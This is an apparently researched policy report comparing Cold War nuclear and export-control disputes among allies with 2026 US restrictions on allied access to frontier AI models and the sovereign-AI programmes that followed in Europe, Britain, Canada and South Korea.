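The uncertainty also kept individual scientists from sharing information. By 1949, Zinn refused to discuss any classified subject with British visitors until someone clarified the rules. In September 1949, Cockcroft complained that some approved areas had never opened. But when an American negotiator asked whether the exchange was worth continuing, Cockcroft said it had certainly been helpful.

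Cooperation on health protection was more successful than cooperation on reactor technology. American, British and Canadian specialists met in 1949, 1950 and 1953 to agree on safe limits for radiation exposure. They could do this without describing a weapon or a production plant, much as the Network could finish its testing guidance in 2026 without using a restricted model.

By the end of 1949 the three governments were close to a much fuller partnership. The United States offered complete exchange if Britain limited its own production, and Britain accepted much of the plan. On 2 February 1950 the US commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a senior scientist at Harwell, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. This ended the plan, although Hewlett and Duncan doubt it would have succeeded anyway.

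Fuchs had attended a three-country conference in Washington in 1947 about which secrets to release. Another Soviet agent, the British diplomat Donald Maclean, served as a secretary to the joint committee and fled in 1951. So the Americans had good reason to fear leaks through Britain. But Fuchs did his worst damage during the war, while working inside the American project at Los Alamos, and no later ban on sharing with Britain could undo that damage.

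The exchange continued in a reduced form after the Fuchs case. In a memorandum that seems to date from late 1953, Arneson wrote that it was continuing in the nine areas, though the United States had been "more restrictive" than Britain would have liked.

### Did secrecy contribute to the Windscale fire?

The Windscale reactors used graphite to slow down neutrons. Neutrons also knock some of the graphite's carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy. If much of this energy escapes at once, it can overheat the reactor. Operators therefore heat the graphite from time to time so that the atoms move back into place and release the energy gradually, a process called annealing. In October 1957, Windscale's Pile No. 1 caught fire during an anneal.

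Devanney gives the popular explanation that the British were on their own after the war and knew very little about how graphite behaves under radiation. Other accounts report that American scientists had warned them about stored energy and even about the risk of fire. The 1948 arrangement would have allowed such a warning, since graphite is a moderator and moderators were on the list. But stored energy does not appear in Hewlett and Duncan's detailed account of the exchange or in the committee's minutes for July 1948, so neither source is evidence that the Americans gave a warning or refused to give one.

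British engineers learned of the danger firsthand in 1952, when Pile No. 1 released stored energy without warning. They then developed the annealing procedure, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. From 1955 they could get American help more easily. A 1954 US law had given the Atomic Energy Commission more freedom to cooperate with other countries, and in June 1955 the US and Britain signed an agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear energy that included exchanging unclassified information, according to a later Commission memorandum.

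In 1957 the operators began to anneal less often, after every 40,000 megawatt-days of operation instead of every 30,000, according to Damn Interesting's *The Windscale Disaster*. This was a new risk, because anneals had been getting harder. Each needed a higher temperature, and pockets of energy remained afterwards. American secrecy in the 1940s does not explain the decision to anneal less often. Sir Alan Cottrell, in his foreword to Lorna Arnold's history of the accident, compared the accident to a battle, with its "misjudgements, professional rivalries, brilliant improvisation". The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) suggests that excess heat in the graphite and human error in fighting the fire both contributed heavily to the risk.

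The popular explanation is more convincing for the reactor's design. Damn Interesting notes that the designers had not planned for annealing, so the instruments could mislead operators during an anneal. By 1952 the core was radioactive and in service, and rearranging its instruments would have been difficult. If British designers had received good data on stored energy in 1947, they might have placed the instruments better. But this assumes the Americans had such data for a comparable reactor. Hanford's reactors were water-cooled, and the large air-cooled research reactor at Brookhaven did not start up until 1950, the same year as Pile No. 1. Secrecy could have contributed to the fire by affecting the design, but nobody has shown that the Americans held back a finding that would have prevented it.

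American safety information may have helped to protect people in north-west England from the Windscale fire. Cockcroft had insisted on filters at the top of the reactor chimneys. Engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies", but they caught much of the radioactive material from the fire. The American Nuclear Society traces the idea for the filters to his worry about a fire at the back of the reactor. Other accounts say he was reacting to a report from the United States that uranium oxide had turned up near a reactor at Oak Ridge. American engineers also learned from the fire, which the American Nuclear Society says helped to inspire later studies of reactor risk.

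Prime Minister Harold Macmillan played down the fire because he was seeking a new agreement to regain access to American nuclear secrets and feared that full disclosure would alarm Congress. The government did not release the full report of its inquiry until 1988. An ally hoping for a higher tier under AI export controls may similarly hide failures that would count against it.

### Why did the partnership return in 1958?

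Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but that alone did not restore cooperation with the United States. British hopes of closer cooperation soon collapsed, according to UK Defence Journal. The United States tested a hydrogen device a month later, which made the British achievement look dated. In the same article, the British nuclear engineer Leonard Owen calls the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made Britain think for itself. Owen had helped to build the programme and had reason to be proud of it, but he did not account for the effort of solving problems that the Americans had already solved.

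Trust between scientists kept contacts alive, but it did not restore the partnership either. William Penney, who led Britain's bomb design, reportedly learned a lot about American work over dinners with former colleagues. Throughout the 1950s, a loose group of scientists, defence officials and intelligence officers in both countries favoured more sharing, but they could not override the law.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower within a week, and by the end of the month the two leaders had met in Washington and set up joint technical groups. Eisenhower had long regarded the McMahon Act as a mistake, and he could now argue to Congress that the Soviet lead made it dangerous for allies to duplicate each other's work. Congress amended the law in the summer of 1958, and the two governments signed their Mutual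 Defence Agreement on 3 July.

Even under the new law, the United States could share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and Britain qualified. Historians disagree about whether Britain's tests of May and June 1957 were of true hydrogen bombs or partly a bluff, but at the technical meetings in 1958 the Americans were surprised by how much the British knew and called a recess. The Americans later described nine of their own warheads.

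Sputnik therefore best explains the timing of the agreement, which Britain could get because of its own capability. The change in the law made the agreement possible, and scientists then shaped much of what the two sides shared. The agreement is still in force. The text as amended in 2024, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, expressly covers technology subject to either country's export controls.

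### Why France got no such agreement

French physicists had also taken part in the wartime work, mainly at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. But France was not part of the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States promised not to pass information to anyone else without each other's consent. Britain was therefore already helping to withhold nuclear information from France before the United States cut Britain off in 1946.

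After Sputnik, the 1958 law allowed the United States to resume nuclear cooperation with Britain but not with France, which had no bomb and so could not meet the law's condition. France tested its first bomb in February 1960 but still got no comparable agreement. However, the United States agreed in 1959 to sell France enriched uranium for a prototype submarine reactor, and American officials secretly advised French weapon designers from the 1970s.

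Passing the technical test was therefore not enough. American officials doubted French security, partly because a communist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, had led France's atomic programme until 1950. They also disliked President de Gaulle's insistence on a fully independent force and worried that helping France would encourage West Germany to want a bomb. With only two countries to compare, we cannot tell which of these concerns mattered most.

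Britain did not use its new position to help France, and in 1957 Macmillan and Eisenhower agreed neither to assist nor to actively hinder the French nuclear programme. An ally that moves to a higher tier of access may lose interest in the complaints of allies still in lower tiers.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The nuclear case suggests that a written exemption for safety work may not be enough to secure access, since the US could still withhold information on topics on the 1948 list. An AI rule that allowed "safety testing" could have the same problem if officials decided case by case what the term covered. Britain kept supplying uranium and welcoming American visitors while complaining about how little it received, so the case does not show that unequal access makes allies stop cooperating.

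Information also flowed in a different direction. In 1948 Britain mainly wanted American data to make its own reactors safe, while in 2026 British testers were finding flaws in American products.

The US government owned the nuclear secrets, and the McMahon Act barred companies such as General Electric, which ran Hanford, from offering them to Britain. AI developers today can invite foreign testers themselves, although the White House's request of September 2026 limited that freedom without a new law.

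British engineers could not measure the graphite at Hanford from a laboratory in Oxfordshire, whereas UK AISI can test a model in California from London. But British scientists kept what they had learned at Los Alamos after the US cut them off, and they used it to build a bomb without American help. Testers who can only send questions to a model learn much less about how to build a model themselves.

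AI models also go out of date much faster than reactors. What British engineers learned about graphite in 1952 was still useful in 1957, because the same graphite was still in the core. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after ten weeks, so a delay that would have mattered little to a reactor designer can last most of a model's time as the newest version.

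## What did later disputes over pipelines, machine tools and satellites do?

America's allies kept cooperating with it on export controls after the major disputes of the 1980s and 1990s, but sometimes on worse terms. After the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, several allies distrusted its motives for years. Japan tightened its own controls after a Japanese company illegally sold machine tools to the Soviet Union. Canada regained much of a lost exemption by accepting American control over re-exports. European satellite makers tried to build satellites without American parts.

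### How CoCom decided

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the allies' informal committee on exports to communist countries, and it worked in Paris until 1994. By 1990 it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

The US National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a report on export controls, describes how CoCom made decisions. Members kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear items and one for industrial goods with military uses, and reviewed all three every four years. Every decision needed consensus, which meant that no member objected, even if some were unenthusiastic.

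A product's sensitivity determined who could approve its sale. Suppose a West German company wanted to sell a computer to a Soviet hospital. If the computer was among the most sensitive industrial goods, the company's application went to all the members, and any one of them could block it. If it was much less advanced, the West German government could decide alone.

CoCom relied on each government to license and police its own companies. The United States also controlled many items CoCom did not, and it required buyers in one allied country to get permission before re-exporting certain American goods to another. Congress had told the president to certify allies whose controls met a legal standard. Most exports to certified allies would then need no licence, but by 1991 no president had certified any country. The National Academies concluded that American industry's worries about export controls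 came almost entirely from the rules allies did not share.

### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

On 13 December 1981, Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of Solidarity, an independent trade union. According to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019), NATO had prepared joint sanctions in case the Soviet Union invaded Poland, but had no agreed response to repression by Poland's own government. European governments wanted time to determine Moscow's role. On 29 December, President Reagan announced sanctions on the Soviet Union without the Europeans, who reportedly had five hours' warning. The sanctions included a suspension of export licences for oil and gas equipment.

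The suspension threatened a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, because European companies were building turbines and compressors for it with American technology. US officials feared that the gas would give Moscow leverage over their allies. By one estimate, West European imports of Soviet gas would double between 1980 and 1988, to about 30% of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, but only 5–6% of Western Europe's total energy. The pipeline also meant work for European factories in a weak economy. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that Soviet orders for this and other gas pipelines might total $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s.

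Over the next six months, American officials argued about whether to apply the ban to European companies that already had contracts. The State Department opposed this but used the threat of it to bargain. In March 1982 the European Community, the EU's forerunner, agreed to cut imports of about 60 Soviet products, worth some $150 million. By May the OECD had raised interest rates on credit to the Soviet Union. On 22 June, Reagan extended the ban to foreign affiliates of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences. European governments had made their concessions partly to avoid the extension. They could also see that American farmers were free to sell grain to the Soviet Union, since Reagan had lifted an earlier embargo.

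Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all said they would defy the ban, according to a newspaper report of 3 September in the archive Papers Past. In August the European Community (1982) had formally called for the ban's withdrawal. Britain and France used blocking laws to forbid companies on their territory to comply. Paris ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its compressors, and the company did so despite Washington's orders not to. In late August Washington cut off American exports to Dresser France and to Creusot-Loire, a French-owned company. American officials were expected to do the same to John Brown Engineering, a British company whose equipment dockers in Scotland were loading onto a Soviet freighter.

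The United States ended the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them, although the two sides had not settled their disagreement. In *East-West economic relations*, Becker (1983) thought the controversy faded in 1983 largely because the allies had turned their attention to deploying new nuclear missiles in Europe.

The damage to cooperation lasted longer than the sanctions. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, a history written for the National Academies, judge that the dispute "poisoned the well" with the leading CoCom members for many years. CoCom had never approved the American pipeline ban, but officials in these countries often failed or refused to distinguish such unilateral measures from CoCom's shared aims. No other member later agreed to require permission for re-exports or to make intrusive checks on how foreign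 buyers used dual-use goods. But most had opposed these practices before 1982, so they might have refused anyway.

CoCom became stronger under Reagan. His administration put money and staff into modernising its headquarters and pressed other members to follow the industrial list more closely. This effort continued despite the pipeline dispute, which probably did not cause it, since Wallerstein and Snyder describe the effort as part of a policy that Reagan began before the Polish crisis.

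Some of the resentment remained in 1990, when members of an American panel visited allied countries. According to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991), almost nobody they met in Europe wanted to abolish export controls. But British industrialists called American re-export rules "damned interference" and said many firms avoided American partners because they feared US policy would change.

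There is less evidence that companies elsewhere avoided American suppliers for this reason. In an essay on US export controls, Mastanduno reported such a shift in tightly controlled sectors, but Wallerstein and Snyder call the evidence largely anecdotal. The panel found no South Korean companies cutting American content to escape the controls. American businesspeople in Japan could not name any products developed mainly for that purpose, except possibly in civilian nuclear power.

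In 1985 Congress generally protected existing contracts from new foreign-policy controls and required the president to consult it before imposing such controls. These changes helped companies plan but gave allied governments no say.

In 1982, France could resist American controls by ordering a factory on its own soil to ship finished compressors. Allies lacked that option in June 2026 because Anthropic was an American company under American orders, and France could not make it keep Fable 5 running.

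### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1983 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan supplied the Soviet Union with advanced machine tools, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computer controls for them. Both companies broke rules that their own governments had accepted. The Soviet Union used the tools to make quieter submarine propellers.

The sale became public in 1987 and caused an uproar in Washington. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and Japanese television replayed the scene for months. A 1988 trade law penalised both companies, but Congress softened the penalties. Bown explains in *The Return of Export Controls* that a complete ban would have cut the US military off from useful products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

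Allied governments did not defend the sale as they had defended the pipeline contracts. Bown reports that their own investigations found more violations and that few NATO members were enforcing their controls properly. Norway passed a new export-control law in December 1987.

The changes in Japan are better documented. Before the scandal, licensing officials had mainly checked that the paperwork was in order. Afterwards, the trade ministry increased its export-control staff from 43 to 106 and began to consider a company's past compliance before granting some licences. In 1989 customs officers made special checks on about 450,000 exports, 7% of the total, and physically inspected a quarter of those.

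By 1990, American businesspeople in Tokyo thought that Japan "may be the best CoCom partner" the United States had. They attributed this to Japan's embarrassment, its wish to avoid another trade quarrel, and its increased worry about leaks of military technology. Although Japan was doing more to enforce the shared CoCom rules, its officials still objected to American re-export rules and urged Washington to trust CoCom members more.

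CoCom also tightened its shared standards. In January 1988 it set up a working group to define what an effective licensing and enforcement system required, and in June 1990 its members agreed to meet the full standard by April 1991. The American penalties did not become law until the summer of 1988, so they cannot have prompted the group's creation, although the threat of them may have helped.

The scandal also hurt allies that had not been involved. Two months before it broke, a National Academies panel reported that about 40% of American manufactured exports in 1985 needed a licence, and that export controls cost the US economy roughly $9.3 billion that year. The report created political momentum for looser rules, which other CoCom countries wanted too. Wallerstein and Snyder say the scandal ended any serious attempt to loosen them under Reagan. A single leak from an allied safety institute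 could similarly lead Washington to delay access for all allied institutes.

### Satellites without American parts

In 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its munitions list, which mostly covers weapons. The State Department controls exports of items on that list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). After the move, European manufacturers needed American permission to export a satellite containing even one listed American part.

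Congress ordered the change after two investigations into rocket failures, which Hoffner (2020) describes in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed. An insurance broker would not insure further launches without a report on the cause, so the Chinese launch company invited outside experts to review the failure. Some came from Loral, which had built the satellite, and others had worked for American and European aerospace companies, but no US officials took part.

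The satellite's export licence did not cover information about the rocket, and American officials worried that the experts' advice could help China build better missiles. The government heavily fined Loral and another American company, Hughes, which had allegedly helped China after an earlier failure. Although China was a rival rather than an ally, people investigating an AI failure could have the same problem, because an explanation that helps an engineer prevent the next failure might also help someone build a weapon.

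The change also made astronomers and other researchers fear for their international projects, the American Institute of Physics reported in 2001. A Reagan-era directive had kept fundamental research outside ITAR, but the new law made it unclear whether the directive still protected work on research satellites.

From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, built without controlled American parts. They appealed mainly to customers who wanted to sell or launch satellites in China, which American rules prevented. The first went up on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

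American manufacturers lost a large share of the world market around this time, but estimates of how much differ. The earliest estimate in the table comes from a study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The Space Review, an online magazine, gives another, and Breaking Defense repeats one from CSIS, the think tank that later published Hoffner's article. Hoffner cites a 2007 survey by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department.

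| Estimate | US share before the change | US share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Study in the Los Angeles Times | 75% | 45% in 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% |
| CSIS, in Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |
| 2007 government survey | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Hoffner | – | 69% in 2013 |

Hoffner argues that the new rule explains much less of the fall than its critics claimed. The industry counts revenue from a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. A rule introduced in 1999 could therefore have had little effect on revenue before 2002. The rule can hardly explain a drop of 30 percentage points in 2000 if the study in the Los Angeles Times counted launches, though it might explain more of the drop if the study counted new orders.

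The market was also shrinking. World revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine. The magazine said export controls were clearly hurting American companies, but that it might be impossible to measure how much. Then the dot-com crash bankrupted several American satellite businesses. The American share later recovered to 69% while the ITAR controls were still in force, although it might have been higher without them.

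In an official 2007 survey, 202 companies reported a total of $2.35 billion in foreign sales lost to licensing problems from 2003 to 2006. That is about $590 million a year, or 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its total revenue. A larger Commerce Department survey published in 2014 estimated losses of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012, or roughly $250–500 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, put the loss in satellite manufacturing at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, more than three times the 2007 survey's figure.

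Most companies would have gained from looser rules, so they had a reason to give high figures. In the 2014 survey, 223 companies, about a fifth of those that answered the question, said American controls had encouraged foreign competitors to offer ITAR-free products. Only 23 said they had moved production or research abroad because of the rules.

The European substitutes were less independent of American parts than they looked. State Department investigators found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable ITAR-free satellite, had always contained controlled American parts. Some American suppliers had failed to get export licences. Thales Alenia Space, which made the satellite, had dropped its whole ITAR-free range by 2013.

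The rule probably cost American companies some sales, especially to Chinese operators, which, according to The Space Review, stopped buying satellites subject to American controls. But it is unlikely to have caused most of the fall in market share.

Allied complaints do not seem to have been decisive in ending the rule either. In May 2011, State and Defense department officials told Congress that commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list without threatening national security, as reported in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014, about 15 years after leaving it. Hoffner thinks Congress agreed because military space budgets were shrinking, commercial demand was growing and the ban on sales to China would stay.

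### Canada's lost exemption

Canada had its own tier under an exemption dating from 1954, which let American companies send it many unclassified military goods without a licence. The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1999), published and effective on 12 April, removed several kinds of items from the exemption, including firearms, their ammunition, and certain missiles and spacecraft. Companies that had relied on the old exemption had 30 days to apply for a licence or stop.

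The United States had evidence that goods were being diverted through Canada. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, counts 19 investigations and seizures linked to the exemption. In three of them, goods had reached China, Iran or Pakistan, and the other 16 were attempted diversions or technical violations. In one case, investigators accused an Iranian intelligence group of setting up a Canadian company to obtain parts for Hawk missiles.

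The State Department also justified taking the exemption away by citing a rise in companies' voluntary disclosures of their own violations. Several companies still admitted after April 1999 that they had wrongly sent technical data or services to Canada, even though the government's decision might have discouraged them from coming forward. But American authorities may punish a company less if it confesses, and an allied safety institute reporting a flaw in someone else's model has no such incentive.

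Negotiations with Canada took longer than expected. Murphy and Forsythe's *Conflicts on Export Controls and Defense Trade Matters*, which dates from at least a year into the dispute, describes participants who had thought they would have a deal by then. Canada eventually changed its laws to cover everything on the American munitions list and created a register of people and companies allowed to receive controlled goods. It also required American approval before anyone re-exported these goods or transferred them within Canada. In return, the State Department broadened the exemption on 30 May 2001, almost 26 months after cutting it, but kept some exclusions, such as missile technology.

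Canada accepted a kind of control that European members of CoCom had refused for dual-use goods after 1982. It had more to lose by refusing, because its defence industry was closely integrated with the American one.

The new exemption did not always work. GAO found that State Department officials gave different answers about whether the same type of ammunition powder needed a licence. Soon after the exemption was broadened, officials mistakenly refused to let a company use it to bring target aircraft into the United States for a NATO exercise. The company cancelled its plans, and the rest of the exercise was cancelled too. In 2000, Washington had proposed similar exemptions for other countries and opened talks with Britain and Australia. Those two countries obtained a broad exemption only in 2024, through AUKUS, their defence pact with the United States.

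### Comparing the disputes

| Dispute | Were allies consulted? | Was the rule published? | Did they have substitutes? | Was it reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline sanctions | Yes, but the US then acted alone | Yes, two days after the June extension took effect | Some equipment was already finished in Europe | Yes, less than five months after the extension |
| Toshiba-Kongsberg penalties | Japan and Norway had agreed to CoCom's rules, but Congress chose the penalties | Yes | Not tested; the US military itself relied on some of the companies' products | No, but Congress softened them before passing them |
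| Satellite controls | No known consultation | Yes | Partly; some "ITAR-free" satellites contained American parts | Yes, after about 15 years, but not for China |
| Cuts to Canada's exemption | Yes, according to the State Department | Yes, on the day it took effect | Few | Partly, after almost 26 months |

Agreement about the purpose seems to have mattered more than publication in how allies reacted to the four measures. The United States published all four, so publication cannot explain why the reactions differed. Japan and Canada had their own reasons to stop military technology from reaching the Soviet Union or Iran. European governments did not agree that they should stop the pipeline, and they resisted despite months of discussions with Washington.

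Lifting restrictions quickly did not guarantee that trust would recover quickly. The pipeline sanctions on European companies ended sooner than the satellite controls or the cuts to Canada's exemption, yet they left the best-documented resentment. Allies might therefore remember the June directive, which lasted 18 days, long after it ended. But four disputes over very different goods are too few to establish a rule.

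### Disputes that left little record

Historians know most about disputes that reached newspapers, courts or Congress, because CoCom's members discussed individual sales in confidence. If a British official persuaded an American colleague to drop an objection, the only record might be a note in a closed file. Well-known cases such as the pipeline dispute therefore probably make open defiance look more common than it was.

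Allies can also withdraw cooperation quietly. Wallerstein and Snyder report that by the mid-1980s other CoCom members were not enforcing controls on some less advanced goods. They no longer considered these goods strategic but had failed to persuade Washington to remove them from the list. Some members were also reluctant to press countries outside CoCom to adopt similar controls, and American officials largely overlooked this.

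These governments stayed in CoCom, so its membership list would not have revealed a problem. Governments discovered many of the weaknesses in enforcement only when the Toshiba-Kongsberg scandal forced them to investigate. A similar decline among safety institutes might go unnoticed until a serious incident led someone to check.

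## How have allies responded to losing access?

Since June 2026, allied governments have put more money into their own AI and made new agreements with one another, but they have also kept buying American chips and asking for American models. The best-known EU and British projects began before the June directive, so it cannot have caused them. South Korean officials cited the directive while expanding an existing programme.

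### Projects that were already under way

The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the directive. It proposed two laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with strategies for open-source software and for AI in the energy sector. President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology that keeps its hospitals and power grids running, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

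The largest sum listed in Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) is €200 billion for data centres by 2036, followed by an extra €120 billion for semiconductors and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres). Open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years. Most of these figures are investment targets, not public budgets, so much of the money would have to come from private investors.

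The EU wanted more independence even before the June directive. In January, Burwell and Propp (2026) argued in *Digital sovereignty*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the Trump administration's hostility in 2025 had already accelerated EU efforts to depend less on Silicon Valley and China. The directive gave supporters of the two proposed laws a good example to use with the European Parliament and member governments, which have to approve them.

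Britain's project to build a "sovereign" frontier model, one that the country could run without a foreign supplier, also began before the directive. The British startup Cosine is building the model, called Lumen Sovereign. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and eight other organisations signed memoranda to help shape its uses, security and governance, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. The memoranda are not orders for the model. On 9 June, three days before the directive, BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own 'Frontier' AI model* (2026) gave reasons including resilience, security, skilled jobs and keeping advanced AI available in the worst case.

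City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reports that Cosine is training the model with computing power from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, and that customers will be able to run it entirely on their own systems. No foreign government could then switch it off remotely. The shutdown of Fable 5 strengthened the case for sovereign AI. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls the loss "the perfect example of the risk" and gives late 2026 as the delivery target.

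Britain's total spending on AI sovereignty is unclear. Besides the £500 million programme, City AM mentions a £400 million plan, while SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* gives a figure of £1.1 billion. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

### South Korea expands its programme

South Korea already had a national project in which companies competed to build general-purpose models with local technology. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced that the country would also have a cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Developers would make it by training existing Korean models on security data. In *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, Park (2026) connects the plan to the American restrictions, but in the remarks Park quotes, Bae justified it by saying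 that attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws.

The following week, Bae said the model was for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reported on 3 September that the government had chosen a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build it. That left less than four months to launch the model by the end of the year, which might be enough to adapt an existing model but not to train a rival to Mythos 5.

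Other Koreans blamed the directive more directly. On 31 August Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the president's AI council, said that controls on the best models could return at any time and that Korea had to keep its own ability to build them (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). A security executive at the technology company LG CNS said some people had asked why Korea needed its own security model when it could use Mythos, and answered that export controls kept recurring and a country could not leave its cyber defence to others (남, 2026, *해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*). Ha used to run an AI centre at Naver Cloud, and LG CNS wants to sell such a model, so both speak for an industry that benefits from this fear.

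The largest commitment was the South Korean science ministry's September plan to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) in a homegrown model, reported in The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the new programme is due to start in March 2027, a month after the ministry picks two finalists in the older project. The older project's weaknesses may explain the new spending just as well as the directive does, since Ha acknowledged doubts about whether its models could compete with the world's best.

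The South Korean government has set aside 3.9 trillion won, or 83% of the programme's budget, for 10,000 Vera Rubin processors from the American company Nvidia, and the rest for training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The US government controls exports of those chips too, but South Korea would still be less exposed to a sudden ban because chips already in a Korean data centre would keep running. The programme also has a modest aim, which is to compete with the leading Chinese open models rather than the best American ones.

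### Britain pays for models and for testing

On 24 October the British government announced AI spending for its coming budget, partly to reduce dependence on other countries. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, and an extra £120 million for UK AISI. The institute's increase is larger than the £100 million in public funding that The Decoder reported for it in April.

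AI minister Kanishka Narayan said Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the same package includes a £100 million laboratory for detecting biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. Britain is therefore preparing to lose access again while also planning important work that would be harder without these models.

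### New partnerships between allies

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October, the day after Narayan confirmed that American companies could again share models early with UK AISI. The two countries plan regular exchanges on new risks and testing methods, and will explore swapping staff and coordinating tests, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They will send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes intelligence partnership also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, so the agreement does not really exclude Washington.

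Canada made a much broader agreement with the EU on 30 October. The Canadian government says sovereignty requires secure access to AI, along with energy and vaccines (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). The same day, Canada became the 39th country in the EU's joint supercomputing programme (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers will be able to use JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

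For safety institutes, the most interesting part is a promise to work towards mutual recognition of AI safety assessments, which might let an EU authority accept a Canadian assessment of a model instead of repeating it. But Scott (2026) found in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* that only three of the technology measures had moved beyond proposals: a digital trade agreement, a competition agreement and the supercomputing membership.

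The model restrictions were at most one reason for this alliance. Canada and the European Union (2026) attribute it to geopolitical tension, economic fragmentation, climate change and competition for resources, and they also regret American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. They would probably have moved closer together even if Anthropic had never switched off Fable 5.

The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint workshop in October, a smaller step but one that dealt directly with testing. The Japanese institute presented its project to build safety tests for AI used in Japan, and the South Korean institute explained how it attacks models that handle images and sound as well as text. 日本時事新聞 notes that the Japanese institute's international work had until then centred on American and British institutes and American companies. The two institutes announced no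 signed agreement or plan for their next project.

On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration that promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing tools and results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its signatories, but not the American, British, German or Japanese governments, though others can still join. American developers were thus willing to make safety promises to allies without their own government's signature, but it is unclear whether they could keep those promises if the US government objected.

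### Closer ties with Washington and its companies

While planning for more independence, the EU joined Pax Silica, which the United States had launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Britain, Japan, South Korea and three EU countries, including Finland, were already members, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). MLex's *EU splits on US-led initiative* reported that the EU was divided between those who wanted access to American AI chips and those who feared for its autonomy.

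EU governments were due to authorise the EU's membership of Pax Silica on 3 June, the day the Commission presented its sovereignty package, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. Stratfor's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026) reports that the EU joined on 23 June, together with Germany and the Netherlands. By then, Europeans had been without Fable 5 for 11 days. The directive did not stop the EU from joining, but reversing a decision it had spent months negotiating would have been awkward. The European Commission argued in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation would itself contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty.

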